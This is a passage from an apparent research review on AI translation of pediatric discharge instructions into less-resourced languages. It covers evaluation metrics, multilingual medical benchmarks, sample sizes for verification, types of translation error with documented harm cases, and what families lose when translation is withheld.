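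The margin would be hard to choose because nobody has worked out how many more dangerous pages to expect when LaBSE drops by 0.01. The answer also depends on which score is used, since the less-resourced languages did significantly worse on the last two comparisons in the table. Their lower COMET score could mean that the translations were worse, or only that the wording differed from the professionals'.

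Another problem with LaBSE is that literal translations seem to score higher, even though readers may not want them. After the models translated the professional translations back into English, these scored 0.92 to 0.94, while Claude Opus 4.5's own translations scored 0.987. The gap probably doesn't mean that the model translates better than the professionals. It is more likely that models translate more literally, and a literal translation is easier to turn back into the original English.

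For medical instructions, the worst weakness of a similarity score is that over a long text it hardly changes when one crucial word is wrong. Suppose a document has 50 sentences that each score 0.98, and one of them loses its "not". Even if that sentence's score fell to zero, the average would drop by only 0.02, less than half of what Anyaegbuna and colleagues consider meaningful. The real drop would be far smaller, because "take this with food" and "do not take this with food" share nearly all their words and are about the same thing. Similarly, changing 5 ml to 50 ml adds only one digit. Anyaegbuna and colleagues warn that such scores may miss wrong doses and reversed instructions.

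Sentence Transformers' *LaBSE*, a widely downloaded version of the model, processes at most 256 tokens at a time. Unless someone splits a longer document into pieces, the score covers only the opening and can miss the instructions about when to come back, which are often at the end.

Back-translation can also hide errors before any program scores them. A model may fix a garbled sentence while translating it back, as human back-translators sometimes do. Or a model might invent a Somali word for "limping" and then translate it back correctly. The back-translation would look perfect, but no Somali reader would understand the word. Using a different model for the back-translation guards against this, and across 1,550 matched pairs it changed the average score by only 0.0009. But models trained on much of the same web text can make the same mistakes.

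Two features of the test probably made it easier than a hospital's daily work. The researchers chose documents whose English originals and professional translations into all eight languages were already public, so the models may have seen both in training. To check for this, the researchers shuffled the sentences and repeated the test. In 83% of the combinations of model and language, the score didn't change significantly, but Claude Opus 4.5's score in Tagalog fell by 6%, which may mean it had partly memorized the texts. The documents were also polished, unlike a note a tired doctor types at the end of a shift.

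Tagalog is an unusual stand-in for other less-resourced languages because medical Tagalog uses many English words. The models left 68% of the English medical terms untranslated in Tagalog, compared with 24% in Haitian Creole. Leaving those terms in English may be good translation in Tagalog. Anyaegbuna and colleagues worried that the untranslated terms inflated the scores, but they found no correlation between the share of English terms and the LaBSE score when they pooled the two languages. This is reassuring about individual documents, but we can't infer from it how the models would do in a language that has its own words for most of those terms.

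The test provides good evidence that these models no longer fail wholesale in Tagalog and Haitian Creole, because translating a page of nonsense back into English would not reproduce the original. In Haitian Creole this is probably progress since ChatGPT-4, which made potentially significant errors in a third of its translations. The study included no other less-resourced languages, but Somali is among the languages listed in Hugging Face's *LaBSE*, so someone could run the same test on it now. A good result would justify paying people to read the pages, but it would not replace them. Anyaegbuna and colleagues likewise conclude that their data cannot support relaxing human review of critical medical documents.

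### Medical questions in nine languages

*HealMed*, published in August 2026, tests whether models can answer medical questions. It has 1,000 items in each of nine languages: 300 multiple-choice questions, 300 pairs of statements whose relationship the model must judge, and 400 open questions. Two medical experts fluent in both the source and target languages checked and corrected every translated item.

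The researchers tested 14 models on the first two kinds of item. They subtracted each model's average accuracy in Thai, Swahili and Zulu from its average in English, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese and Chinese. This gap was 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points for the five proprietary models, which people can use only through the companies that own them. Most open models, which anyone can download, had much larger gaps, such as 9.7 points for Gemma-3-27B, 21.7 for Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode and 26.8 for Qwen2.5-72B. The three models with medical training had gaps of 13.6 to 20.8 points. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers to protect patients' privacy may therefore be choosing a model that is much weaker in Swahili.

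Averaging three languages hides most of the trouble, because it was concentrated in two of them. Compared with English, the 14 models lost 5.9 points on average in Thai, about the same as in Japanese and Chinese. They lost 15.4 points in Swahili and 28.9 in Zulu. The scores on MedQA, a set of 75 questions from medical licensing exams, show how much the models differ:

| Model | Released | English | Thai | Swahili | Zulu |
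|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 95% | 93% | 93% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 92% | 97% | 97% | 88% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 99% | 99% | 95% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 99% | 88% | 89% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | 88% | 85% | 91% | 75% |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | May 2025 | 85% | 71% | 59% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open) | December 2024 | 85% | 81% | 69% | 35% |
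| Qwen2.5-72B (open) | September 2024 | 76% | 69% | 43% | 23% |

One question is worth 1.3 points, so small differences in the table mean little. Claude Opus 4.8's 20-point drop from English to Zulu is too large to dismiss, although its average gap across all three languages was no more than 5.5 points.

Some of the lowest scores may not reflect medical knowledge. On another set of 75 exam questions, Qwen3-32B without its reasoning mode got only 1 right in Zulu, far fewer than random guessing would get. The model probably failed to give usable answers. The researchers allowed only 32 tokens per response, so a model that began with an explanation could run out before answering.

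The open questions come closer to what the Somali parent needs, because the model has to write the answer. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.31 out of 5 in the six higher-resource languages and 4.35 in the other three. All eight open and medical models tested on these questions scored lower in those three languages than in the other six. Across the ten models, 10% of the English answers scored below 3, compared with 47% in Swahili and 60% in Zulu. Most of these low scores were due to language problems. In Zulu, 64% of answers had problems with medical terms, 53% had serious fluency problems and 31% mixed in another language or used the wrong one, while 23% had a low safety score.

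Another model, GPT-5.5, gave all these scores. The researchers compared its scoring with that of medical experts on 45 answers each in Thai, Chinese and Japanese. Agreement was 0.77 in Thai, 0.56 in Chinese and only 0.11 in Japanese, where 1 is perfect agreement. They made no such comparison in Swahili or Zulu, so GPT-5.4's excellent score in those languages depends on scoring by a closely related model that nobody had checked there.

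*Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an older and broader test, supports the same conclusion. It covered 56 models in 12 languages, and nearly all of the models did markedly worse in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. The results probably understate what current models can do, because the models date from 2025 or earlier and the researchers ran GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting. The researchers also trained small models on their own multilingual medical data, which more than tripled performance in the four languages. Anyone who has the data can therefore fix much of the gap in small models.

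HealMed's three lower-resource languages come from classes 2 and 3 on the scale by Joshi and colleagues. HealMed includes no languages from classes 0 and 1, which have the least data.

### How machine-translated questions distort a test

Most multilingual tests are machine translations of English tests, which can lower or raise a model's score. If the translation garbles a question, the model loses points for the translator's mistake. If the translation follows the English word for word, the question may be easier than it would be in natural Zulu for a model that learned most of its medicine in English.

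HealMed kept both the machine-translated and the corrected versions of its questions, so the effect of correction could be measured. On the multiple-choice and statement items, correcting the translations changed a dataset's average score, up or down, by 4.9 points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu, after adjustment for the change in English. Scores in every higher-resource language changed less. The 5.8-point change is larger than any proprietary model's gap, so a test with uncorrected questions could create such a gap or hide it.

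These shifts are surprisingly large given that the experts changed only 1.8% of the words in Swahili and 1.1% in Zulu. One changed word can reverse a question's meaning, but some of the shift may be due to chance, because the researchers generated only one response per question, at a setting that makes many models' responses vary from run to run. Four of the six datasets also have only 75 questions.

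On open questions, scores were lower with the corrected versions in 18 of 24 combinations of language and dataset. The researchers suggest that the judging model may give higher scores to the literal phrasing of machine-translated text. If so, tests built entirely by machine would overstate model performance most in the languages where the fewest people can check them.

### Current models rarely decline

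Very few of these answers were refusals. Of 400 open questions in each language, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, explicitly declined six in Swahili (1.5%) and eight in Zulu (2.0%). GPT-5.4 declined none in Swahili or Zulu and one each in Portuguese and Japanese. Gemini 3 Flash declined none in any language.

GPT-4o's few refusals could come from OpenAI's policies as much as from any limit of the model. Either way, a hospital cannot count on current models to decline when their Zulu is poor. The open and medical models gave many bad answers in Zulu, and no company monitors requests to the ones people download and run themselves.

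*CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) tested abstention by telling 13 models to decline medical questions if they were unsure, and measuring how often they did so rather than give a wrong answer. Every model did worst in the less-resourced group of Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali. DeepSeek-R1's rate fell from 91% in mid-resource languages to 84% in this group, and the rate for Phi-4-mini, a small model, fell from 91% to 25%. CLINIC is one of the few medical tests to include Somali, but its main results average Somali with the other three languages, and the newest models it tested are from 2025.

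### How many pages a test needs

To verify Somali for discharge pages, people have to read translated pages and count the ones with clinically impactful errors. Even if they find none, the strength of their conclusion depends on how many pages they read.

If a fraction *p* of all pages have such an error, the chance that *n* randomly chosen pages are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* unless *n* is small.

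| Pages read, all clean | Highest error rate that still fits the result |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 22 | 13% |
| 34 | 8% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Anyaegbuna and colleagues used 22 documents. If bilingual doctors had read all 22 in Tagalog and found no errors, the true error rate could still have been 13%. Showing that the rate is below 1% requires about 300 pages if none has an error, about 475 if one does, and about 630 if two do.

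A test this strict will often fail a system whose error rate is within the limit. If the true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit, the chance of getting 300 clean pages is only 22%. Reading 630 pages and allowing two bad ones raises the chance of passing to about 39%. A system has to be far better than the limit to pass usually. At a true error rate of 0.1%, it passes the 300-page test about 74% of the time.

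The arithmetic also assumes that the pages are a random sample of those the hospital will translate and that the readers catch every serious error. If they miss one bad page in five, 300 clean pages support only the claim that fewer than 1.25% of pages contain a serious error. Reading 300 versions of the same template would provide much weaker evidence than reading 300 different pages.

In the Seattle study, the Spanish sample was too small to give a precise error rate. Martos and colleagues found clinically impactful errors in 7% of the sections the AI translated into Spanish, and 8 of the 34 sets of instructions (24%) contained at least one. The 95% confidence interval for that 24%, calculated by Wilson's method, runs from about 12% to 40%, so a hospital could not tell whether one family in eight or two in five would get flawed instructions. The sample was large enough for Somali, because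 33 of the 34 sets were flawed.

Professional translators would not have passed a 1% test either. Raters found clinically impactful errors in 4 of their 34 Spanish sets and 11 of their 34 Somali sets. A hospital should therefore test professional translations the same way, or it could reject an AI for error rates it already accepts from people.

The median set of instructions in Seattle had 243 words, so 300 sets come to about 73,000 words, the length of a novel. At least two people should read them all alongside the English. That is feasible for Somali in Seattle, but probably not for a language with three qualified readers in the whole country, so hospitals would do well to share the work and the results.

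Staff can make better use of the readers' time by adding a separate set of sentences chosen because they are full of doses, negations, times and warning signs. These sentences would expose the errors that LaBSE misses, and readers could mark each one in seconds. The set cannot be used to estimate how often a normal page goes wrong, because it contains far more details that are easy to get wrong, but staff can use it to rule out a system before anyone reads 300 pages.

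### What developers' language lists promise

Developers publish much weaker information. Meta lists the languages that each of its Llama models supports, and its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives eight for Llama 3.1 and 3.3 and 12 for Llama 4. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of the documentation, names Tagalog among the 12. Somali is on neither list.

A model card is a developer's description of a model and its limits. The card for Llama 4, reproduced in NVIDIA's *llama 4 scout 17b 16e instruct*, states that Meta trained the model on 200 languages but supports only 12. The card lists use in other languages as out of scope, though developers may train the model further for them. This restriction is not built into the model, which will still respond to a parent who writes in Somali.

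Whether a language is on such a list is a poor guide to how well the model performs in it. Llama 3.3's eight supported languages include Thai but not Japanese or Zulu. On HealMed's four sets of multiple-choice questions, the model did better in Japanese than in Thai on two and worse on the other two. In Zulu it scored between 27% and 47%. A hospital couldn't tell from the list that the model works much better in Japanese than in Zulu. Listed languages can also work poorly. Microsoft's translator offered Somali, but its Somali pages in Seattle were full of errors.

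*Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the card for Meta's newer open model, released in August 2026, gives even less detail. Its one sentence on language ability states that the model was trained on data from more than 100 languages. A hundred pages of Somali would be enough to include Somali in that count. The card's main benchmark table has no multilingual test.

Anthropic publishes scores instead of a list of supported languages. Its *Multilingual support* gives each model's score on a general knowledge test in 14 languages, as a percentage of the same model's score in English. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.2% in Swahili and 98.5% in Yoruba. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest model in the table, reaches 94.0% in Swahili and 87.0% in Yoruba. In an older table in Anthropic's *multilingual support*, Yoruba scores ranged from 46.1% to 78.9%, depending on the model. The two tables use different versions of the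 test, so the comparison is rough, but an improvement this large is almost certainly real.

These scores are more useful than a list because they let a hospital compare models and see that the cheap one's score drops the most in Yoruba. But they only measure how well a model picks the right answer to a question, which it can do in a language it writes badly. Somali is not in the table. Anthropic says its models are capable in many languages beyond those it tested, and advises users to test the ones they need.

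### What a verification record should contain

A hospital that runs its own test should write down enough for a stranger to repeat it. For Somali discharge pages, the record might look like this:

| Item | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| System | The exact model version, the instructions given to it, its reasoning setting and any glossary | Models with similar names can differ by 10 points or more in one language |
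| Language | Northern Somali or Maay, and English into Somali only | A pass in one dialect or direction is weak evidence for another |
| Task | Written discharge instructions for children, and whether staff typed them or used templates | Messy text produces more errors than polished text |
| Pages | How many, how staff chose them, and whether they were ever public | Public pages may have been in the training data |
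| Readers | How many per page, their qualifications, whether they knew which version was the AI's, and how often they agreed | One harsh or lenient reader can decide the result |
| Comparison | Professional translations of the same pages | It separates a bad system from a strict reader |
| Pass mark | The definition of a serious error and the highest acceptable rate, both fixed before the test | Otherwise people can move the mark to fit the result |
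| Result | The number of bad pages, the interval around the rate, and every serious error in full | "Passed" hides the difference between 30 clean pages and 300 |
| Validity | The date, the person responsible, and what ends the approval | Somebody has to notice when the system changes |

The hospital should keep the test pages off the internet, so that the next model cannot learn them.

A new model version makes the record invalid, even if the vendor describes it as an improvement. Newer models usually do better in less-resourced languages, but not always. On HealMed's four multiple-choice sets in Zulu, Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) scored lower than o4-mini (April 2025) on three and tied on the fourth. The hospital would face the same risk if its vendor switched to another company's model.

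Smaller changes can also void the verification. Switching to a cheaper model in the same family, lowering the reasoning setting, or rewriting the model's instructions changes the system, as does compressing an open model to fit on a smaller computer. Meta reports that its two compressed versions of Muse Glimmer lose 0.2% and 1.0% on average across 15 common benchmarks, but those averages don't establish how much they lose in Somali. The verification still holds after a button redesign or price change, as long as the vendor confirms in writing that the model is the same.

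If the vendor can keep the old version running, the hospital has time to test the new one before switching. If not, staff can run the new version on the saved pages the same day and have readers check the doses and negations first. Finding no errors in sixty pages would support only the claim that fewer than 5% of pages contain errors, so Somali is unverified again until the readers finish the rest, and the pages should go back to a human translator in the meantime.

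## Tracing translation errors to patient harm

Raters who call a translation error clinically impactful are predicting what it could do to a patient. The error injures someone only if a reader misses it and acts on it, and nobody corrects it in time. Researchers have measured the frequency of errors in far more detail than what happens afterwards.

### From a wrong word to a wrong dose

*Are We Speaking the Same Language?* (Gaunt, 2007) describes a Spanish-speaking mother who picked up a cream for her baby's inflamed rash. The label, half in Spanish and half in English, read "Aplicarse once cada dia til rash is clear." This was meant as once a day, but "once" is also the Spanish word for eleven, so she applied the cream up to 11 times a day. The rash got worse, though the baby suffered no permanent harm. Gaunt points out that the same mistake with an oral medicine could have been much more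 serious.

The mother had little reason to doubt the label, because a number made sense there. Gaunt doesn't say whether a person or a computer wrote it, but computers were producing similar labels. In *Accuracy of computer-generated, Spanish-language medicine labels*, Sharif and Tse (2010) found at least one error on half of the labels they tested. The errors included "once a day" turned into "eleven times per day". According to Fox News' *Drug label accuracy getting lost in translation*, they generated 76 labels with 13 programs that Bronx pharmacies used. Pharmacy Times reports that 43% of the labels mixed English and Spanish.

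Nearly all the pharmacies in the survey said that a pharmacist checked the labels, but most of these pharmacists weren't fluent in Spanish. They could confirm that a label had printed and that the drug's name was right, but they probably couldn't tell that "once", which is Spanish for "eleven", would mislead the customer. Fox News also mentions a man who took 11 pills of each of his two blood pressure medicines instead of one.

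Those programs are much older than current AI, but wrong dosing frequencies still reach patients. *Lost in Translation* (2024), a notice for patients about medication errors, describes a pharmacy computer that translated "inject once daily" into Spanish as "inject three times a day" for the drug liraglutide. The pharmacy dispensed the drug with the wrong instructions several times before anyone noticed, and nobody knows whether the patient was harmed.

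Readers sometimes catch translation errors themselves. In *Understanding language barriers within patient portals*, 14 of 20 Spanish-speaking caregivers reported using online translation to read text that wasn't in their preferred language. One believed that their son had a very serious liver problem, then looked for more information and found that the online translation was wrong. The error frightened the family, but the caregiver corrected it before it affected the boy's treatment.

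The chance that a flawed document leads to an uncorrected mistake is a product of four probabilities:

P(uncorrected mistake) = P(error) × P(reader misses it) × P(reader acts on it) × P(nobody corrects it in time)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps happened. Suppose readers miss 80% of errors, act on half of those they miss, and go uncorrected half the times they act. If 24% of documents contain an error, as in the Seattle hospital's Spanish AI translations, about 5% of families would make an uncorrected mistake. At the Somali rate of 97%, about 19% would. The 24% and 97% come from data, but the other three numbers are guesses. Whether a mistake injures anyone depends on the content, since extra skin cream is less dangerous than extra blood pressure pills.

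### Kinds of error

The six kinds of error below mislead readers in different ways. Translations in quotation marks are English renderings of what the reader would have seen.

| Type | English original | Translation | Possible result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | "I do not feel good", followed by an instruction to take rescue and controller medicines | "I do not feel good", with the instruction missing | A child with worsening asthma goes without medicine | Martos and colleagues |
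| Wrong term | Check the nasogastric tube before each feeding | Check the "test tube" | Nobody checks the feeding tube | Martos and colleagues |
| Wrong number or frequency | Inject once daily | "Three times a day" | Triple the dose | *Lost in Translation* |
| Lost or reversed negation | Hold the kidney medicine | "Keep taking kidney medicine" | The patient takes a drug the doctor wanted to stop | Khoong and colleagues |
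| Abbreviation | You were seen in the ED | "Education department" | Confusion about which department to contact | Khoong and colleagues |
| Gibberish | By mouth; two times | "By the little"; "two kiss" | No usable instruction | Fox News |

An omission can be the hardest error to notice because the remaining text may be good. The asthma example leaves a visible gap, since a parent would expect advice after "I do not feel good". But if a translation drops one of ten warning signs, the parent sees a normal list of nine.

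A translation can also keep every instruction but attach some to the wrong conditions. One doctor in the study by Khoong and colleagues told a patient to see their regular doctor the next day for refills, and to seek care immediately for confusion, severe abdominal pain or vomiting. In the Chinese version, the confusion and pain became reasons to see the family doctor for refills the next day. The words about seeking treatment immediately were still there, but a patient in an emergency could easily have waited a day.

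Abbreviations cause problems even when the tool recognizes them, because patients, unlike clinicians, may not know what the letters stand for in any language. In the study by Wu and colleagues, professional translators called text harmful when the tool mistranslated an acronym or left it unexplained.

Potentially harmful errors were more common in sentences that tell patients what to do. In the Chinese translations, Khoong and colleagues found such errors in 16% of sentences about medicines and 12% of those about follow-up, compared with 5% of those explaining a diagnosis or result. The corresponding Spanish rates were 6%, 5% and 2%. An average over all sentences therefore understates the risk in the instructions a parent is most likely to act on.

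### Fluent errors and obvious nonsense

A fluent error gives the reader a clear but wrong instruction or fact. In the spoken translations that Feinberg and colleagues tested, "sciatica", a kind of nerve pain, became "cyst". A patient would understand the sentence and leave with the wrong diagnosis.

Such errors persist even between languages with plenty of digital text. For *Fluent but not fail-safe* (2026), Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues translated 310 German radiology reports into English with DeepL in January 2026. Eight radiologists rated the translations, and 65% of their ratings were good or excellent. But DeepL translated "Mehrsklerosierung", which refers to increased hardening of tissue such as bone, as "multiple sclerosis", a disease of the nervous system. In another report it named the wrong joint.

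People make fluent errors too. DeCamp's *When Intoxicado ≠ Intoxicated* describes how staff in a Florida emergency room in 1980 took the Spanish "intoxicado" to mean drunk or drugged when it meant food poisoning. The mistake delayed critical care, and the patient became quadriplegic. "Intoxicated" was plausible in an emergency room, which may be why nobody questioned it in time.

In a pilot study, *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) found that users reacted more strongly to errors in fluency, such as bad grammar, than to errors in meaning.

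In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether translation errors changed what people did. They asked 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, D.C., to help a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost. Each visitor saw four Spanish messages with English translations, rated each translation, and chose which of two pictures matched the message. The second and third translations contained errors. In one, "I stepped on letters and signs of many languages" became "Write letters and signs of many languages", which pointed visitors to a wall of handwritten notes instead of a decorated floor.

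Visitors with good Spanish noticed all kinds of errors. Those with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but missed changes in meaning, and those with none didn't reliably notice either. Misleading errors made both of these groups choose the wrong picture more often, but didn't make visitors less confident. After a wrong choice, people were more likely to compare the Spanish and English texts, but this didn't help unless they knew Spanish well.

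Like the visitors with no Spanish, the Somali parent can read the translation but not the original. The evidence from these visitors is weaker than it looks, though, because there were only 63 of them, or about 21 for each type of error, so the study could easily have missed a modest ability to spot mistakes. English speakers who checked the test materials beforehand did detect the clumsy sentences. The researchers also created the errors deliberately. A parent caring for a sick child might read more carefully than someone playing a game in a museum, but might also be exhausted.

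Obvious nonsense at least gives the reader a reason to ask for help. Few parents would act on the Seattle translation's warning of "changes in poetry" after surgery. The hospital's scoring guide partly reflects this, rating the readable "test tube" as more harmful than the unintelligible word that replaced "limping".

But a nonsensical translation is safer only if the reader can find out what the page was supposed to say. If the garbled word is a warning sign and the parent has nobody to ask, the parent is no better off than if the translator had left the warning sign out.

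Newer models write less-resourced languages more fluently, which may make their errors harder to notice. Suppose an old system makes errors on 90% of pages, and its language is so bad that readers notice 70% of the flawed pages. They would miss the errors on 27% of all pages. If a new system makes errors on 20% of pages but readers notice only 10% of those, they would miss the errors on 18% of all pages. The new system is still better, but it makes undetected flawed pages only 1.5 times rarer, even though it makes flawed pages 4.5 times rarer overall. These rates are invented, and no one has measured how well Somali readers spot errors in Somali discharge pages.

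### How errors add up over a document

A family takes home a whole document, so even a low error rate per section can mean a high chance of at least one error. If a fraction *p* of sections have a clinically impactful error, and errors occur independently, a document with *n* sections has at least one such error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The Seattle documents averaged 4.35 sections each. The table compares the formula's predictions for a document of that length with what Martos and colleagues observed.

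| Language | AI, predicted | AI, observed | Professional, predicted | Professional, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 26% | 23.5% | 26% | 11.8% |
| Vietnamese | 90% | 82.4% | 47% | 38.2% |
| Simplified Chinese | 96% | 88.2% | 61% | 58.8% |
| Somali | Over 99% | 97.1% | 45% | 32.4% |

The formula is close for AI but predicts too many flawed documents in every case, partly because the documents varied enormously in length. Suppose 41% of sections have an error, as in Vietnamese. A document with one section has a 41% chance of being flawed, and one with eight sections has about a 98% chance, for an average of 70%. If the same nine sections were split evenly, each document would have about a 91% chance. Uneven lengths lower the share of flawed documents because the extra sections in a long document mostly add errors to a document that already has one.

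Errors also cluster within documents. A document full of surgical terms is harder to translate than one about a cold, and a term the translator gets wrong in one section may come up again in the next. The clearest case is the professionals' Spanish translations, where all 10 flawed sections were in only 4 documents.

Separating the two causes requires knowing how many sections each document had. Chance also contributes, especially in Spanish, where the AI's predicted and observed rates differ by one document out of 34.

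The results from Kong and colleagues are consistent with the same calculation. They found potentially harmful errors in at most 1% of sentences. At that rate, at most about 6% of full instruction sets should contain such an error, and they found no more than 6% that did.

Long documents are the riskiest. A 1,177-word document might have 20 sections. At the AI's Spanish error rate, about three in four documents of that length would contain a clinically impactful error. A hospital could reduce this risk by cutting text that the family doesn't need, as long as it keeps the doses and warning signs.

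Errors in the Somali AI translations were clustered, with 136 flawed sections in 33 documents, or about four each. A parent who noticed one flawed section and had it corrected would still have about three left on average.

### Errors that start in the English

Khoong and colleagues found that some of the errors they counted were correct translations of faulty English. Someone reading the English can probably tell that "low back stain" should say "strain" because the words look alike, but a faithful translation loses that resemblance.

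Spelling and grammar mistakes roughly tripled the odds of a potentially harmful error in the Chinese translation. Informal English raised those odds almost sixfold, but that estimate comes from only 10 sentences and could be anywhere from 1.4 to 25. In one of those sentences, "if you pass out" became "if it happens outside" in Spanish. The odds of a potentially harmful error in Spanish were four times as high when the instructions required more than an eighth-grade reading level.

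Misread instructions can harm patients even when nothing has been translated. Gaunt describes a father who spoke English as a second language and whose child's antibiotic label read "Take 4 cc (4/5 teaspoonful)". He didn't know what "cc" meant and read the fraction as four and a half teaspoons, more than five times the intended dose. After five doses, the child had severe diarrhea, and the father took the child to the emergency department. A perfect Somali translation that kept the fraction could have caused the same mistake.

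Hospitals should separately record errors caused by unclear or incorrect English source text, because a better translator won't fix them. For each serious error, a reviewer can check whether the English was clear and correct. If it wasn't, the hospital needs to change its template or how its doctors write.

### What happened to readers and patients

Most research on machine-translated instructions rates potential harm, and none of it tracks what families did with the instructions at home. The review by Elliott and colleagues found no study that involved patients.

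Hibbs, Nizam and colleagues (2026), in *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent*, came closer by testing what readers understood. They recruited Bengali and Sylheti speakers in London who preferred medical information in one of those languages, and asked them to imagine helping a friend or relative with myeloma, a blood cancer. They randomly gave each person a Bengali booklet about treatment translated by either Google Translate or a professional. The main test was whether participants understood that the treatment would not cure the cancer but could help the patient live longer and better.

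Independent assessors, who didn't know which translation was which, found 11 errors in the machine version that completely changed the meaning or made the text unusable, and 1 in the professional version. One sentence said the medicine would help kill as many myeloma cells as possible. Google Translate turned it into an instruction for the patient to kill them.

Yet the two groups understood the booklet about equally badly. Only 10 of the 61 people who read the machine translation (16%) understood the aim of treatment, compared with 9 of the 60 who read the professional one (15%). On a true-or-false question about whether the medicines could cure the disease, where guessing would get about 50%, 39% and 48% answered correctly. The groups also rated the clarity of the language similarly, so readers of the machine translation apparently didn't notice how flawed it was.

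These results don't show that the 11 errors were harmless. Hardly anyone understood even the good version, so a bad translation had little room to reduce understanding. The study was also small, and after adjustment for differences between the groups, the odds of understanding with one translation could have been anywhere from a third to three times the odds with the other. The test was about the aim of treatment, so an error in a dose could have left the score unchanged.

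In a later part of the study, participants had a mock consultation with a doctor and an interpreter. Of those given a professionally translated bilingual consent form, 60% understood the aim of treatment, compared with 35% of those given the form only in English. Improving written information can therefore help people understand their treatment, at least when an interpreter also explains it.

The evidence of actual injury consists mainly of individual cases, such as the baby with the cream and the man with the blood pressure pills. They prove that a translation error can lead to injury, but they can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many people read similar labels safely. Many injuries probably also go unrecorded. If a child returns to hospital after the wrong dose, a doctor who can't read the Somali page may blame the parent's carelessness. Incident reports also include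 harm that involved no translation. Gaunt describes a child who became nearly comatose from an overdose after a pharmacist who spoke no Spanish couldn't explain a correct label to the mother.

A trial large enough to measure injuries would be difficult to run. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in injuries from 1% to 2% of families, it would need about 2,300 families in each group. Few hospitals discharge that many Somali-speaking children, and none could ethically give half of them a translation it knew to be dangerous. A less expensive option is for a hospital that already uses AI translation to phone families a few days later with an interpreter and ask which medicine they are giving, how much and how often. The hospital could then compare the answers with the English page and correct any mistakes during the call.

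## Estimating what people lose when AI help is withheld

What a family loses when a hospital withholds an AI translation depends on what help they find instead. Many patients in the US go home with instructions only in English, and untrained interpreters' errors are more often dangerous than professionals' errors. In Rwanda, senior doctors rated AI medical advice above local clinicians' advice in both languages tested, although the models did slightly worse in Kinyarwanda than in English. None of the researchers followed families after a translation was withheld, so a hospital has to estimate the loss from separate findings like these.

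### What patients receive now

Austad, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the quality and equity of patient hospital discharge instructions*, found that only 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English received written instructions in that language, while every English speaker received them in English. They compared the records of 100 adults from each group who had left the same New England hospital between 2017 and 2022. The two groups were similar in age and had the same diagnoses.

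Four of the 20 Spanish speakers got instructions in their language, as did two of 20 Haitian Creole speakers, one of 20 Vietnamese speakers and one of 20 Cape Verdean Creole speakers. None of the 20 patients who preferred other languages, including Somali and Tigrinya, got instructions in their language.

The researchers took 20 patients from each of the five groups, regardless of the group's size, so the 8% is not the hospital's overall rate. If most of the hospital's patients with limited English spoke Spanish, the overall rate would be closer to 20%. The researchers relied on written records, so they couldn't tell whether an interpreter had explained the page aloud.

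Other hospitals more often give patients instructions in their preferred language. According to *Unveiling the gaps*, an observational study of emergency department discharges, 55% of patients who preferred another language got instructions in it, compared with 99% of English speakers. A hospital should therefore count how many of its own instructions are translated before estimating what patients would lose if an AI refused to help.

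The English instructions themselves sometimes leave out more for these patients, and even a perfect translation would not add what is missing. In the emergency department study, 61% of their instructions included when to come back, compared with 91% for English speakers.

Patients also lose out when they have to wait for a professional translation, which usually takes several days. A child on a five-day course of antibiotics could finish the medicine before the Somali translation arrives. Brewster and colleagues add that translation services can be expensive and that hospitals may not use them at all.

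A family can't count on an interpreter either. *Understanding how language barriers in the paediatric emergency care setting influences safety*, a 2026 review, describes an Australian study of 78 emergency visits by 34 patients with limited English. Staff documented an interpreter in only one visit, and performed procedures on 22 of the patients without documenting an interpreter. They may have used interpreters without writing it down. *Communication across language barriers in Nordic paediatric oncology care* reports a survey of staff who treat children with cancer, in which only 27% often used interpreters to tell families about procedures and examinations.

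Older American figures are worse. *Linguistic Barriers in U.S. Neuropsychological Assessment* reports that around 1995, 15% of medical encounters with patients who had limited English had a professional interpreter, 39% had an untrained one, and 46% had none. Hospitals have relied less on untrained interpreters since then, as the risks became better known, so these figures no longer describe current practice.

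### Relatives, untrained staff and no interpreter

An ad hoc interpreter is someone who interprets without training, such as a relative or a bilingual nurse. In 2012, Flores and colleagues published a comparison of ad hoc interpreters, professionals and no interpreter at all. They recorded 57 visits by Spanish-speaking families to the two largest children's emergency departments in Massachusetts, and judged which interpreting errors could have clinical consequences. These are the results, as given in a review, *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes*:

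| | Professional interpreter | Ad hoc interpreter | No interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 20 | 27 | 10 |
| Errors with potential clinical consequences | 12% | 22% | 20% |
| Errors that left something out | 41.9% | 46.3% | 54.2% |
| Errors that used a wrong or nonexistent word | 13.6% | 31.6% | 35.9% |

The table suggests, but can't establish, that ad hoc interpreters are no safer than having no interpreter. Its percentages are shares of errors, so they don't show how many errors each group made or how much the doctor and family managed to discuss. A doctor with weak Spanish and no interpreter may explain less.

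Training made a large difference among the professionals. Those with at least 100 hours of it made fewer errors than the rest (a median of 12 compared with 33), and a smaller share of their errors had potential consequences (2% compared with 12%). Multiplying these figures gives roughly one potentially harmful error every four visits for a well-trained interpreter and four in every visit for a less trained one. This estimate is crude because it rests on only 20 visits, but it suggests that a hospital should ask how much training its interpreters have before treating them as the safe alternative.

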